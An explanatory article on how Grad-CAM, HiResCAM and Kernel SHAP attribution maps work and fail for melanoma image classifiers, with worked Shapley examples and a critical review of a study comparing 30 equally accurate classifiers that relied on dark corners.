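Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a network that could not use part of the image. They trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to the next layer, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network was still fairly accurate, and its top five guesses included the correct label for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for a version without the zeroed weights.

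The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one in the blocked strip. They scored each map by dividing its strength inside the strip by its strength over the whole image, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of squared values. An evenly bright map would score 49%, and a correct one 0%. Grad-CAM averaged about 22% on both sets, and HiResCAM scored 0%.

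By contrast, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, even though the network could use more than half of that area. Each number in the last feature maps depends on a patch of the image much larger than its own cell, so the rows that remained connected still carried information from further down the image. A blank area on a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the network did not use that area.

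Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to the same network and the same chest scans. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Because of the averaging error, someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have wrongly concluded that the network relied on areas outside the lungs.

The error is hard to notice by eye. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps of everyday photographs. For most kinds of object, the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of the answers rated Grad-CAM as more focused on the dog and 26% chose HiResCAM. Yet HiResCAM was provably the accurate method for that network. Grad-CAM also passes a basic check, because its maps change when researchers randomise the network's weights,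 but that check does not test for this error.

### The grid is too coarse for hairs and pigment lines

Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels and reduces them to a final grid of 8 × 8, according to *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). A Grad-CAM map computed from that grid therefore has only 64 values, each covering a square of the image about 37 pixels wide. The software interpolates between these values to enlarge the map to the size of the image, which makes it look smooth but adds no detail. A hair or a line of the pigment network may be only a few pixels wide, so the map can't separate it from the skin on either side.

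Selvaraju and colleagues ran into this limit with bicycles, whose thin frames their maps failed to highlight. They suggested that the 14 × 14 grid was too coarse. Larger features that stand apart from the lesion are easier to find. *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2023) includes a photograph of vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches. Four networks diagnosed it correctly, but their maps highlighted the watermark.

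Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) report in *Med-CAM* that Grad-CAM maps of HAM10000 images often spread into the surrounding skin, fine hairs and lighting artifacts. They treat this as a fault of Grad-CAM and offer their own method as a replacement. But the spread could also mean that the classifier was using the hair or the lighting, and you can't tell from the map alone which explanation is right.

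The same ambiguity affects comparisons with doctors. Jalaboi and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps from 11 CNNs matched the areas dermatologists had marked as relevant on photographs of six skin conditions, none of them melanoma. Overlap scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match. Individual dermatologists averaged 0.66 against their colleagues. The networks may have used different features from the dermatologists, or they may have used the same features and the maps were too coarse or inaccurate to show it. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap should never be used to evaluate an attribution method, because if a network uses the background, a correct map should highlight the background.

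One way to get more detail is to apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, where the feature maps have more rows and columns. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, tested this with VGG-16 on 2,000 everyday photographs. They kept the half of each image's pixels with the highest map values, blurred the rest, and measured how far the network's confidence fell, with a smaller fall indicating a better map.

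| Grid used for the map | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 44.5% |
| 28 × 28 | 72.9% |
| 56 × 56 | 83.8% |

The finer maps were much worse. Early filters respond to edges and spots throughout the image, and a single weight per feature map can't separate the edges that matter from those that don't. Qiu and colleagues propose calculating the map at the last layer and tracing its values back through the earlier layers, which kept the fall below 20% on all three grids. This is promising, but their test kept half the pixels of an everyday photograph, which is much easier than picking out one hair on a mole.

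### Evidence against melanoma disappears

Selvaraju and colleagues use ReLU to remove negative values because they want the map to show where the object of a given class is. When they drew boxes around the highlighted areas of ImageNet pictures, the error rate was 60% with ReLU and 75% without it.

For a melanoma classifier, though, evidence against melanoma matters as much as evidence for it. Suppose a network has learned from ISIC 2019 to treat coloured patches as a sign of a naevus. If its patch filter has a response of 3 and a weight of −1, the patch contributes −3 at its position. ReLU changes this to 0, the same value as plain skin that has no effect on the score. The network might miss a melanoma because of the patch, and the melanoma map would not show the patch's influence.

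Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps before it applies ReLU, so opposite effects can also cancel. A position where a ruler contributes +5 and an even pigment network contributes −5 ends up at 0.

Selvaraju and colleagues show the evidence against a class by reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation. For a network with a single melanoma score, this gives the map for "benign", so both maps are worth making for every image.

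Some networks compute a separate score for each diagnosis. With two classes, the probability of melanoma depends on the difference between the melanoma and benign scores. If hair adds 3 to both scores, the probability stays the same, but the hair still contributes to the Grad-CAM map for each class. Eshghi and colleagues describe a variant, Finer-CAM, that explains why one class has a higher score than a similar one. This is closer to what a doctor choosing between melanoma and naevus would want to know.

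### Highlighting the lesion doesn't identify the reason

Inception v3 has 2,048 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM adds them all together. The sum records the total at each position but not which filters produced it, so a map that covers the whole lesion can't show which structure within it mattered. Young and colleagues called one such map "clinically meaningless" because it covered almost the entire lesion.

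Researchers still read such maps as proof that a classifier works properly. *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning of ResNet50 for High-Sensitivity Melanoma Detection on Dermoscopic Images* (2026) concludes from Grad-CAM maps of six lesions that they "confirm the model correctly attends to dermoscopic lesion regions", and that the maps of malignant lesions concentrate on irregular borders and colour variation. But ResNet-50's final grid is only 7 × 7 at its usual input size, so one cell can cover part of the border, the colours beside it and some surrounding skin. The paper also treats diffuse maps of benign lesions as a sign of appropriately low confidence, although a map's spread does not measure confidence.

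### Is Grad-CAM model-agnostic?

Grad-CAM requires convolutional feature maps and gradients, so the user must have access to the inside of the network. It can't explain a commercial classifier that only returns a probability, or a program that uses a list of measurements instead of an image. Young and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as "model agnostic", but that term normally describes methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

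CAM, the earlier method that Grad-CAM extends, required networks with global average pooling just before the output. Selvaraju and colleagues originally claimed only that Grad-CAM works for a wide range of CNN-based models without altering or retraining them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) calls Grad-CAM "architecture-agnostic" in this sense, but notes that it needs gradients and a carefully chosen convolutional layer.

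Grad-CAM is harder to use with transformers, a newer type of network. Transformers cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and every layer can pass information between distant patches. Researchers have adapted Grad-CAM by arranging the tokens in a grid. But a token may carry information from the far side of the image, so a bright square on the resulting map does not necessarily mean that the evidence was there.

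## How does Kernel SHAP divide a prediction among parts of an image?

Kernel SHAP hides parts of an image, runs the classifier on the partly hidden copies, and works out from the scores how much each part contributed. Unlike Grad-CAM, it needs only the classifier's outputs and also shows which parts lowered the melanoma score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. SHAP stands for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

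Shapley values average a part's effect on the score over many combinations of visible parts, because that effect depends on what else is visible. If the score is 0.9 whenever a ruler or an ink mark is visible, hiding only one of them changes nothing. A simpler test that hid one part at a time would therefore make both look irrelevant.

### Sharing out a score

Suppose a photograph has three regions: a lesion (L), a dark corner (C) and a hair (H). The classifier gives these melanoma scores:

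| Visible regions | Melanoma score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| L | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 |
| L and C | 0.9 |

Adding the hair (H) to any row leaves the score unchanged. Revealing the whole image raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so Kernel SHAP divides the difference of 0.8 among the three regions.

Now reveal the regions one at a time. If the lesion comes before the corner, the lesion adds 0.4 and the corner adds 0.4. If the corner comes first, it adds only 0.2 and the lesion adds 0.6. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so the average contributions are:

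$$\phi_L = \frac{0.4 + 0.6}{2} = 0.5 \qquad \phi_C = \frac{0.4 + 0.2}{2} = 0.3 \qquad \phi_H = 0$$

These averages are the Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For $M$ regions, the value of region $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

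Here $N$ is the set of all regions, $S$ is any set of regions that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of regions in it, and $v(S)$ is the score when only those regions are visible. The term in brackets is how much the score changes when region $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$.

In this example, the lesion alone adds 0.4 to the score and the corner alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.8. The Shapley values split the extra 0.2 equally between them, and the map doesn't show that this part of the score appears only when both are visible.

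### Why use this average?

Shapley values are the only way to divide the score that meets four conditions, which *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets out for image classifiers. The values must sum to the difference between the score for the full image and the score with everything hidden. Two regions with the same effect in every combination must get the same value. A region that never changes the score must get 0. Finally, if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its values must be the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).

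The last condition is useful for ensembles, which average the outputs of several classifiers. Young and colleagues found it hard to see how to apply attribution maps meaningfully to an ensemble. With exact Shapley values, the ensemble's map is the average of its members' maps, although this average could hide one member's strong reliance on an artifact.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set of conditions. One condition, consistency, matters for comparing classifiers. If revealing the dark corner raises Model B's score by at least as much as Model A's, whatever else is visible, then the corner's value can't be lower for Model B than for Model A. This guarantee applies to exact values computed with the same regions and the same method of hiding them. If the regions or the method differ between the models, the comparison could reverse.

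All these conditions take the scores $v(S)$ as given. They don't determine how to hide part of an image, which is the hardest choice in practice.

### From every combination to a random sample

Each region can be visible or hidden, so an exact calculation for $M$ regions requires running the classifier $2^M$ times. If each of the 89,401 pixels in a 299 × 299 image were a region, the number of runs would have nearly 27,000 digits. Even 50 regions would need about 1.1 quadrillion runs, which would take about 36,000 years at a thousand images per second.

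Kernel SHAP therefore works with a sample. The software first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions, often called superpixels. It then picks random combinations of regions to leave visible, hides the rest, and runs the classifier on each masked copy. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the scores:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the estimated Shapley values, and the software colours each region by its coefficient. In Young and colleagues' maps, green regions raise the melanoma score and red ones lower it.

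An ordinary linear fit would not give Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that it does if a masked copy with $s$ of the $M$ regions visible has the weight:

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

$\binom{M}{s}$ is the number of ways to choose $s$ regions from $M$. The weight is infinite for $s = 0$ and $s = M$, which forces the formula to match the score exactly when all regions are hidden and when all are visible.

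In the example with three regions, the weight is 1/3 for every other combination. The fit must therefore start at 0.1, end at 0.9, and come as close as possible to these six scores:

| Visible regions | Classifier's score | Fitted score with values 0.5, 0.3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| H | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L and C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| L and H | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C and H | 0.3 | 0.4 |

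No other values that sum to 0.8 give a smaller total squared error. The remaining errors of 0.1 occur because the lesion and the corner reinforce each other, an effect that a sum of separate contributions can't represent.

With more regions, the weights favour copies that are almost fully hidden or almost fully visible. For 50 regions, the 50 copies with one region visible and the 50 with one region hidden together carry about 23% of the total finite weight. These copies show most directly the effect of one region alone and the effect of hiding it in an otherwise complete image.

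### What replaces a hidden region?

A CNN needs a number for every pixel, so to leave a region out, the software has to fill it with something, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image.

When some parts of an image are hidden, Lundberg and Lee define the score as the classifier's average score over all inputs that match the visible parts. This average is impractical to calculate for photographs, so they offer two simplifications. The first assumes that the parts vary independently, so the software can fill the hidden parts from any training image and average the resulting scores. The second also assumes that the classifier is linear, so one run with average values in the hidden parts is enough. However, neural networks aren't linear, and neighbouring parts of a photograph are strongly dependent on each other.

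Using a fixed fill-in value takes little compute because each masked copy needs only one run, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes this method as highly sensitive to the value chosen. The paper makes this point about tabular data, where a neutral value is rarely available. Skin images have the same problem, as the dark corner shows.

#### A dark corner under a black mask

If Kernel SHAP fills the hidden regions of the same photograph with black, the dark corner looks the same whether it is "visible" or "hidden", so the same classifier responds to it in every masked copy.

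| | Fill-in that hides the corner | Black fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing visible | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Score with L | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score with C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score with L and C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of L | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value of C | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value of H | 0 | 0 |

The corner has disappeared from the map, although the classifier hasn't changed. The starting score now includes 0.2 of the corner's original 0.3, and the lesion has the other 0.1. Anyone who looked only at the second map would conclude that the classifier relied entirely on the lesion.

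Both columns contain exact Shapley values, and each column's values add up to the difference between its first and last scores, so more runs wouldn't restore the corner's credit. The only sign of the missing credit is the starting score of 0.3, which most maps don't display.

Young and colleagues present a Kernel SHAP map, alongside a Grad-CAM map, as evidence that one model relied on dark corners, but they don't state the fill-in value. If the SHAP map highlights those corners, the fill-in was probably not black, because black would have left them almost unchanged. Without the value, though, a reader can't tell which other artifacts the method might have missed.

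The choice of what replaces a hidden part is easy to overlook because it is often a single setting in the software. DIANNA's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Binary MNIST Model using KernelSHAP*, a tutorial on classifying handwritten digits, replaces hidden parts with 0, which means black. The digits are white on a black background, so hiding a blank area changes nothing and its Shapley value is always 0. The empty centre of a handwritten 0 is a good way to tell it from a 1, but this map could never show that a classifier used it.

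#### Is there a better fill-in value?

Researchers have studied this problem mostly with Integrated Gradients, a method that follows the gradient of the score along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The baseline serves the same purpose as the fill-in value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the black baseline "often pathological" because black pixels are themselves features. It notes that the average ImageNet picture is a uniform grey, which is close to the middle of the data but unlike any real photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats every baseline as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

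Each fill-in hides some artifacts and leaves others. Grey, white or the average skin colour would hide a dark corner, but white would leave a white reflection in place. Blurring removes a thin hair, but a large dark corner stays dark, so Kernel SHAP could miss the corner almost as completely with a blurred fill-in as with a black one.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the same failure in medical images in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for instance, low values can indicate disease because they mean that normal muscle contractions are absent. A baseline of zeros matches those values and suppresses the attribution where it should be strongest. The researchers recommend using a generated image of the same patient without the disease as the baseline. On three medical datasets, this gave more faithful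 maps than the standard baselines.

Such a baseline could be worse than a grey one for finding shortcuts, though. An image generator that removed a melanoma and kept everything else would also keep the dark corners. The corners would then be identical in the baseline and the photograph, so their attribution would be 0, as with a black baseline. Testing for reliance on dark corners requires a baseline that shows the same lesion with bright corners.

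No single baseline value suits every artifact, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to networks that model physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with every map because each baseline defines a different comparison. In its tests, the maps' faithfulness scores changed little between a zero and a mean baseline. But each baseline had its own reference values, so the similar scores don't show that the choice is harmless. Both columns in the dark corner example would also score perfectly against their own references.

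### Masked images can confuse the classifier

A photograph with 25 of its 50 regions painted grey looks unlike any image in a classifier's training data, so the classifier's score may depend on the pattern of grey patches as well as on the parts that remain visible.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the paper's example of a flatworm photograph. When the researchers removed parts of the photograph, a ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It made such mistakes whether they removed the most important parts, the least important parts or random ones. The textbook notes that "crossword puzzle" is not an unreasonable label for a picture full of square holes.

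This error is easy to spot in a classifier with a thousand labels. A melanoma classifier has no label for crosswords, so the holes can affect only its melanoma score. They might raise it, for example, if the classifier treats their jagged edges as an irregular border. A simple check is to mask patches of plain skin and see whether the score changes. If it does, some of the values on the map probably reflect the mask.

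Jain and colleagues show that transformers reduce the problem. A transformer works on separate patches, so the software can leave out hidden patches instead of painting over them. A CNN such as Inception can't do this because its filters need a complete grid of pixels.

### Regions that occur together

Images with dark corners usually have four of them. Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 to the melanoma score if at least one corner looks dark, and the fill-in value makes a hidden corner no longer look dark. Hiding any one corner has no effect, because the other three are enough to raise the score. Each corner still has a Shapley value of 0.1, because each is equally likely to be the first one revealed. Shapley values therefore show a cue that hiding one region at a time would miss, but each corner gets only a quarter of the value of a lesion that adds 0.4 in a single region. Measuring the cue's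 full effect requires adding the four values or treating the corners as one region.

A fixed fill-in value also creates impossible combinations, such as a picture with three dark corners and one grey one. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) distinguishes three ways to fill in the missing parts. The baseline approach uses fixed values. The marginal approach draws values from the data, ignoring the visible parts, and averages the scores. The conditional approach, which follows Lundberg and Lee's original definition, averages only over values that fit the visible parts, so it would fill in the fourth corner as dark if the other three were dark.

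The conditional approach gives more realistic images, but it can assign a nonzero value to a feature that the classifier does not use. Suppose half of all photographs have both dark corners and a gel edge, and the other half have neither. The classifier's score is 0.5 with dark corners and 0.1 without them, and the gel edge has no effect. If nothing is visible, the expected score is 0.3. Revealing the gel edge raises it to 0.5, because the corners must then be dark. Revealing the corners first also raises it to 0.5, and whichever feature is revealed second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the gel edge and the corners each get a value of 0.1.

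That may fairly describe what an observer can infer about the score from the gel edge, but it misleads someone looking for the cause, who might remove the gel and find that nothing changes. A fixed fill-in that hides the artifact seems better for finding shortcuts, even though it makes the images less natural.

### Sampling noise and faster estimates

Kernel SHAP chooses its masks at random, so two runs on the same image give slightly different maps. Balve and Hendrix (2024), in *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, compared five runs on one breast X-ray. The Kernel SHAP maps differed subtly, while the maps from LIME changed substantially. LIME is an older method that also fits a linear formula to masked copies of the image but weights the copies differently. Young and colleagues also found only small differences between Kernel SHAP runs on skin images.

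Sampling masks in pairs can reduce the noise. Whenever the software draws a mask, it also uses the opposite one, with the visible and hidden regions swapped. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this helps. Fumagalli and colleagues have since explained why it works so well. They prove that paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as fitting a more complicated formula with an extra term for every pair of regions, provided there are enough samples to fit those terms. Paired sampling can therefore account for a lesion and a dark corner that reinforce each other, without calculating the extra term for that pair.

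Fumagalli and colleagues also tried adding terms for groups of three regions, which improved the estimates further. Their image tests used only 9 to 16 regions, few enough to calculate the exact answer for comparison (16 regions need 65,536 runs). In tests on other kinds of data with 60 or more features, the gains were smaller because the method could include only a small fraction of the possible groups. Skin images usually need dozens of regions, so the benefit there may also be small.

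Another approach changes which masks the software draws. With 50 regions, standard Kernel SHAP draws a copy with 25 visible regions less than 1% of the time, and a copy with one visible region about 11% of the time. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, choose every number of visible regions equally often, about 2% each, and adjust the weights to compensate. Their method had roughly half the error of the widely used SHAP software. They also prove that the number of runs enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of regions.

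These methods all approach the exact Shapley values more quickly, but those values still depend on the fill-in. With a black mask, the dark corner's estimated value would still approach 0.

#### Choosing the regions

Each region gets a single value, so if a region contains part of the lesion and a hair across it, the map can't separate their effects. Smaller regions separate them better but need more runs. Balve and Hendrix used 100 regions, and the DIANNA tutorial uses about 200 regions with 1,000 runs. On a 299 × 299 image, 100 regions would average about 30 pixels across, only slightly smaller than the 37-pixel squares of a Grad-CAM map from Inception v3. But SHAP regions can follow outlines in the image, so a dark hair on pale skin may get its own region.

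In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) choose the regions during the computation instead of fixing them in advance. Their method builds a tree by repeatedly merging neighbouring areas of similar colour, from single pixels up to the whole image. Starting from the whole image, it then repeatedly splits the area with the highest total contribution until it reaches its limit on runs. On everyday photographs, it located objects with fewer runs than the standard SHAP approach, which cuts the image into rectangles. The splitting rule could be a drawback for skin images. If a ruler raises the score and an even pigment network beside it lowers the score by the same amount, their total is 0 and the method may never separate them.

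Grouping regions in a hierarchy also reduces the number of model runs needed for an exact calculation. In an example from *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), 50 features in a three-level hierarchy need 4,096 runs, while ordinary Shapley values need $2^{50}$. The grouped calculation produces Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but are calculated using only orders that keep each group together. They therefore depend on how the software groups the regions.

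### How does it compare with Grad-CAM?

| | Grad-CAM | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against melanoma | Removed, unless the user makes a second map for "benign" | Shown as negative values |
| Resolution | Grid of the last convolutional layer (8 × 8 in Inception v3) | Regions chosen by the user, often 50 to 200 |
| Random variation | None | Small differences between runs |
| Access needed | Feature maps and gradients | Inputs and outputs only |
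| Cost per image | One forward and one backward pass | Often hundreds or thousands of forward passes |
| Main choice for the user | Which layer to use | Regions and fill-in value |

Balve and Hendrix found that Grad-CAM took an average of 0.29 seconds per image and Kernel SHAP took 4.48 seconds. At those speeds, mapping 400 images with each of 30 classifiers would take about one hour with Grad-CAM and 15 hours with Kernel SHAP. Their network was small, so a larger one such as Inception would probably take longer with either method.

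The negative values are an advantage for skin images because Kernel SHAP can use red to mark a coloured patch that led the classifier to miss a melanoma.

Shap-CAM combines the two methods. Zheng and colleagues calculate Shapley values for positions in the last feature maps, so they never paint over the photograph. On Inception v3 this would mean 64 positions, few enough to sample well. But the method needs access to the inside of the network and has the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM. It still needs a fill-in value, and Zheng and colleagues use the average of the feature map.

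## What did the comparison of 30 melanoma classifiers find?

Young and colleagues found that two classifiers with the same AUC could give opposite diagnoses for the same melanoma, and that their attribution maps could highlight different parts of the image, in some cases a dark corner. They trained 30 models to compare many solutions to the same task instead of examining one hand-picked network.

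### The images

The images came from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopy images covering seven kinds of pigmented lesion. The researchers kept only the naevi and melanomas, which gave them 5,403 naevus images and 614 melanoma images.

The full collection has more of both, with 6,705 naevus images and 1,113 melanoma images (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset*). Young and colleagues probably kept one photograph of each lesion. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) counted only 7,470 different lesions in the 10,015 images, because doctors had photographed many of them from several angles or at several magnifications. If the same lesion appears in both the training and the test images, a network can recognise it instead of diagnosing it. In DermaMNIST, a popular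 low-resolution version of the collection, 641 lesions appear in both sets.

Young and colleagues set aside 200 naevi and 200 melanomas for testing, which left 5,203 naevi and 414 melanomas for training. A network trained on that mix could be right more than 90% of the time by classifying every image as a naevus. To prevent this, they augmented the melanoma images (usually by rotating, mirroring or zooming) until they had 1,656, or four versions of each lesion. They then drew 15 random subsets of 818 images "from both classes", which presumably means 818 of each.

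If so, a typical subset contains at least one version of about 387 of the 414 melanomas, but only 16% of the naevi. The subsets therefore differ mainly in their naevi, and all 30 models learned what a melanoma looks like from nearly the same 400 lesions. The researchers acknowledge that so little data makes a network more likely to overfit, or learn quirks of its training images, and that this raised their chances of finding spurious correlations. Lynch's 2026 classifier, by comparison, was trained on 68,011 images. The study may well exaggerate how often models trained on large collections rely on dark corners.

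#### The device predicts the diagnosis

HAM10000 also has a strong spurious cue that is much harder to see than a dark corner. Its images come from four sources, and the mix of diagnoses differs greatly between them:

| Source | Melanoma images | Naevus images | Melanoma share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer practice, Queensland | 342 | 803 | 30% |
| Vienna, digital photographs since 2005 | 680 | 1,832 | 27% |
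| Vienna, scanned slides | 67 | 350 | 16% |
| Vienna, MoleMax system | 24 | 3,720 | 0.6% |

The Vienna clinic uses MoleMax, a digital dermoscopy system, to monitor high-risk patients, most of whom have many moles. Almost all of the MoleMax images of naevi and melanomas therefore show naevi. A classifier that recognised only the device, and called MoleMax images naevi and all others melanomas, would be right for 98% of the melanoma images and 55% of the naevus images in the full collection, an AUC of 77%. Keeping one photograph per lesion would probably raise the AUC, because MoleMax already contributed only the latest image from each series of the same naevus.

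A network might not be able to identify the device, because Tschandl and colleagues cropped the MoleMax images and scanned slides to a common size and corrected images that were too dark or had a yellow or green tint. But Bissoto and colleagues suspected that networks use differences in equipment that people can't see, and doing so would improve a network's accuracy on a collection like this one. Young and colleagues don't report results for each source, so it's unclear whether some of their models' accuracy comes from identifying the device.

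Neither kind of map would be good at revealing that a model relies on which camera took the picture, because a slight difference in colour or sharpness across the whole picture leaves no particular area to highlight. The comparison could detect a model's reliance on dark corners much more easily.

### Thirty versions of one network

Every model started from Inception with weights pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers added pooling and dense layers, as well as dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's outputs at each training step so the network can't depend on just a few of them. They chose this design because most published skin cancer classifiers of the time used it.

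They then varied the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. These included the learning rate (the step size $\alpha$ in the training formula), the amount of dropout, the number of passes through the training images, the size of the dense layer, and the rule for updating the weights (SGD or Adam). Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used a Bayesian search, which estimates from the results so far which settings are worth trying next.

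The 30 models had a mean AUC of 85% and a mean sensitivity (recall) of 87%, so on average they caught 174 of the 200 test melanomas. The paper does not report specificity. Young and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar network had an AUC of 86% and dermatologists had about 79%, but they caution that such comparisons have limited value because the test sets differ.

The AUCs varied little between models. The paper gives their "variance" as 1.8%, which probably means a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. But with only 400 test images, an AUC of 85% has a margin of error of about 4 points in either direction, so two models that both score 85% on this test could be a few points apart on a larger one.

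### Seventeen images misled nearly every model

The models often made different mistakes, but at least 25 of the 30 misclassified the same 17 images. This can't be a coincidence, because if each model had been wrong about a random fifth of the images, the chance that at least 25 misclassified even one of the same images would be less than one in a billion. Either the images were misleading, or the models had all learned the same mistake from their shared training data.

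The researchers showed the 17 images to three primary care physicians, who got 4, 5 and 6 of them right. Guessing would get 8 or 9 right, which suggests that most of the lesions looked like the wrong diagnosis and were not merely unclear. One naevus that all 30 models called a melanoma had more than one type of pigment network, which can be a sign of melanoma. The models may have misclassified it for this medically sensible reason, but its Grad-CAM map covered almost the whole lesion and so couldn't confirm this.

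Some of the labels could also be wrong. Pathologists had confirmed every melanoma in HAM10000, but the Vienna doctors accepted many naevi as benign because the naevi had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. Pathologists also sometimes disagree. The three physicians did not assess a comparison set of ordinary images, so we don't know how much worse than usual they did on these.

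### How different are the maps of equally accurate models?

Young and colleagues ran three checks on the maps, and scored the results with the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two pictures one small window at a time:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightness of the two windows, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ measure how much the brightness varies within each, and $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how much the brightness of the two windows varies together. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

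For the first check, the researchers ran each method twice on the same model and image. Grad-CAM produced identical maps. Kernel SHAP's maps differed slightly because it uses random masks, with a mean SSIM of 0.92 between runs and a standard deviation of 0.028.

The second check replaced the weights of one layer after another with random numbers, starting near the output and working back towards the image. Some attribution methods produce much the same map whatever the weights are, because they mostly trace edges. That would be especially misleading for skin lesions, since doctors look for irregular borders and a map that outlined the mole would seem to make medical sense. Grad-CAM and SHAP both passed, as their maps changed when the weights did.

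Finally, the researchers compared the maps of three trained models that all had an AUC of 85%.

| What changed between the two maps | Fall in SSIM, Grad-CAM | Fall in SSIM, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same model run twice) | 0% | 8% |
| Weights of the first layer randomised | 23% | 17% |
| Another trained model with the same AUC | about 20% | about 20% |

Switching to an equally accurate model therefore changed the maps about as much as randomising a layer of the original model. None of the 20% change is noise for Grad-CAM, but some of it is for Kernel SHAP, because repeating the calculation alone changes the maps by 8%. The 17% change from randomising a layer includes the same noise, so comparing it with the 20% is still fair.

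Randomising four further layers had smaller effects, of 4%, 3%, 2% and 4% for Grad-CAM and 3%, 5%, 3% and 7% for Kernel SHAP. If these are successive drops, the totals after five layers are 36% and 35%. The maps would then still have an SSIM of about 0.65 with the originals, and a 20% fall would be more than half of the total drop.

A 20% fall can reflect a large difference between two maps because SSIM counts areas where both are blank as agreement. Suppose one map highlights only the lesion and another only a dark corner, and each highlighted area covers a tenth of the picture. SSIM is close to 0 in those two areas and 1 in the other 80%, where both maps are blank. The average is about 0.8, even though the maps highlight completely different areas. Two maps that highlight the same lesion with slightly different shapes and intensities could also average 0.8, so we can't tell from the average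 alone which kind of difference the researchers found.

There is also reason for caution because three models give only three of the 435 pairs possible with 30. Models with the same AUC can also score the same image very differently, in which case their maps should differ. It would be more surprising if the maps differed just as much when both models were right, but Young and colleagues do not report those images separately.

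### The melanoma with dark corners

In one example, two models, each with an AUC of 85%, classified the same melanoma differently. Model 1 classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.999, while Model 2 classified it as a naevus with a confidence of 0.996. Model 2's maps highlighted the dark corners of the image, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to use a spurious correlation.

The two models clearly disagreed about the melanoma, and their outputs show this without any map. The logits were about 6.9 for Model 1 and −5.5 for Model 2. Model 2's logit corresponds to a probability of 0.4%, so a doctor would have to set the cut-off below 0.4% to catch the melanoma. Neither the AUC nor Model 2's confidence indicated the mistake.

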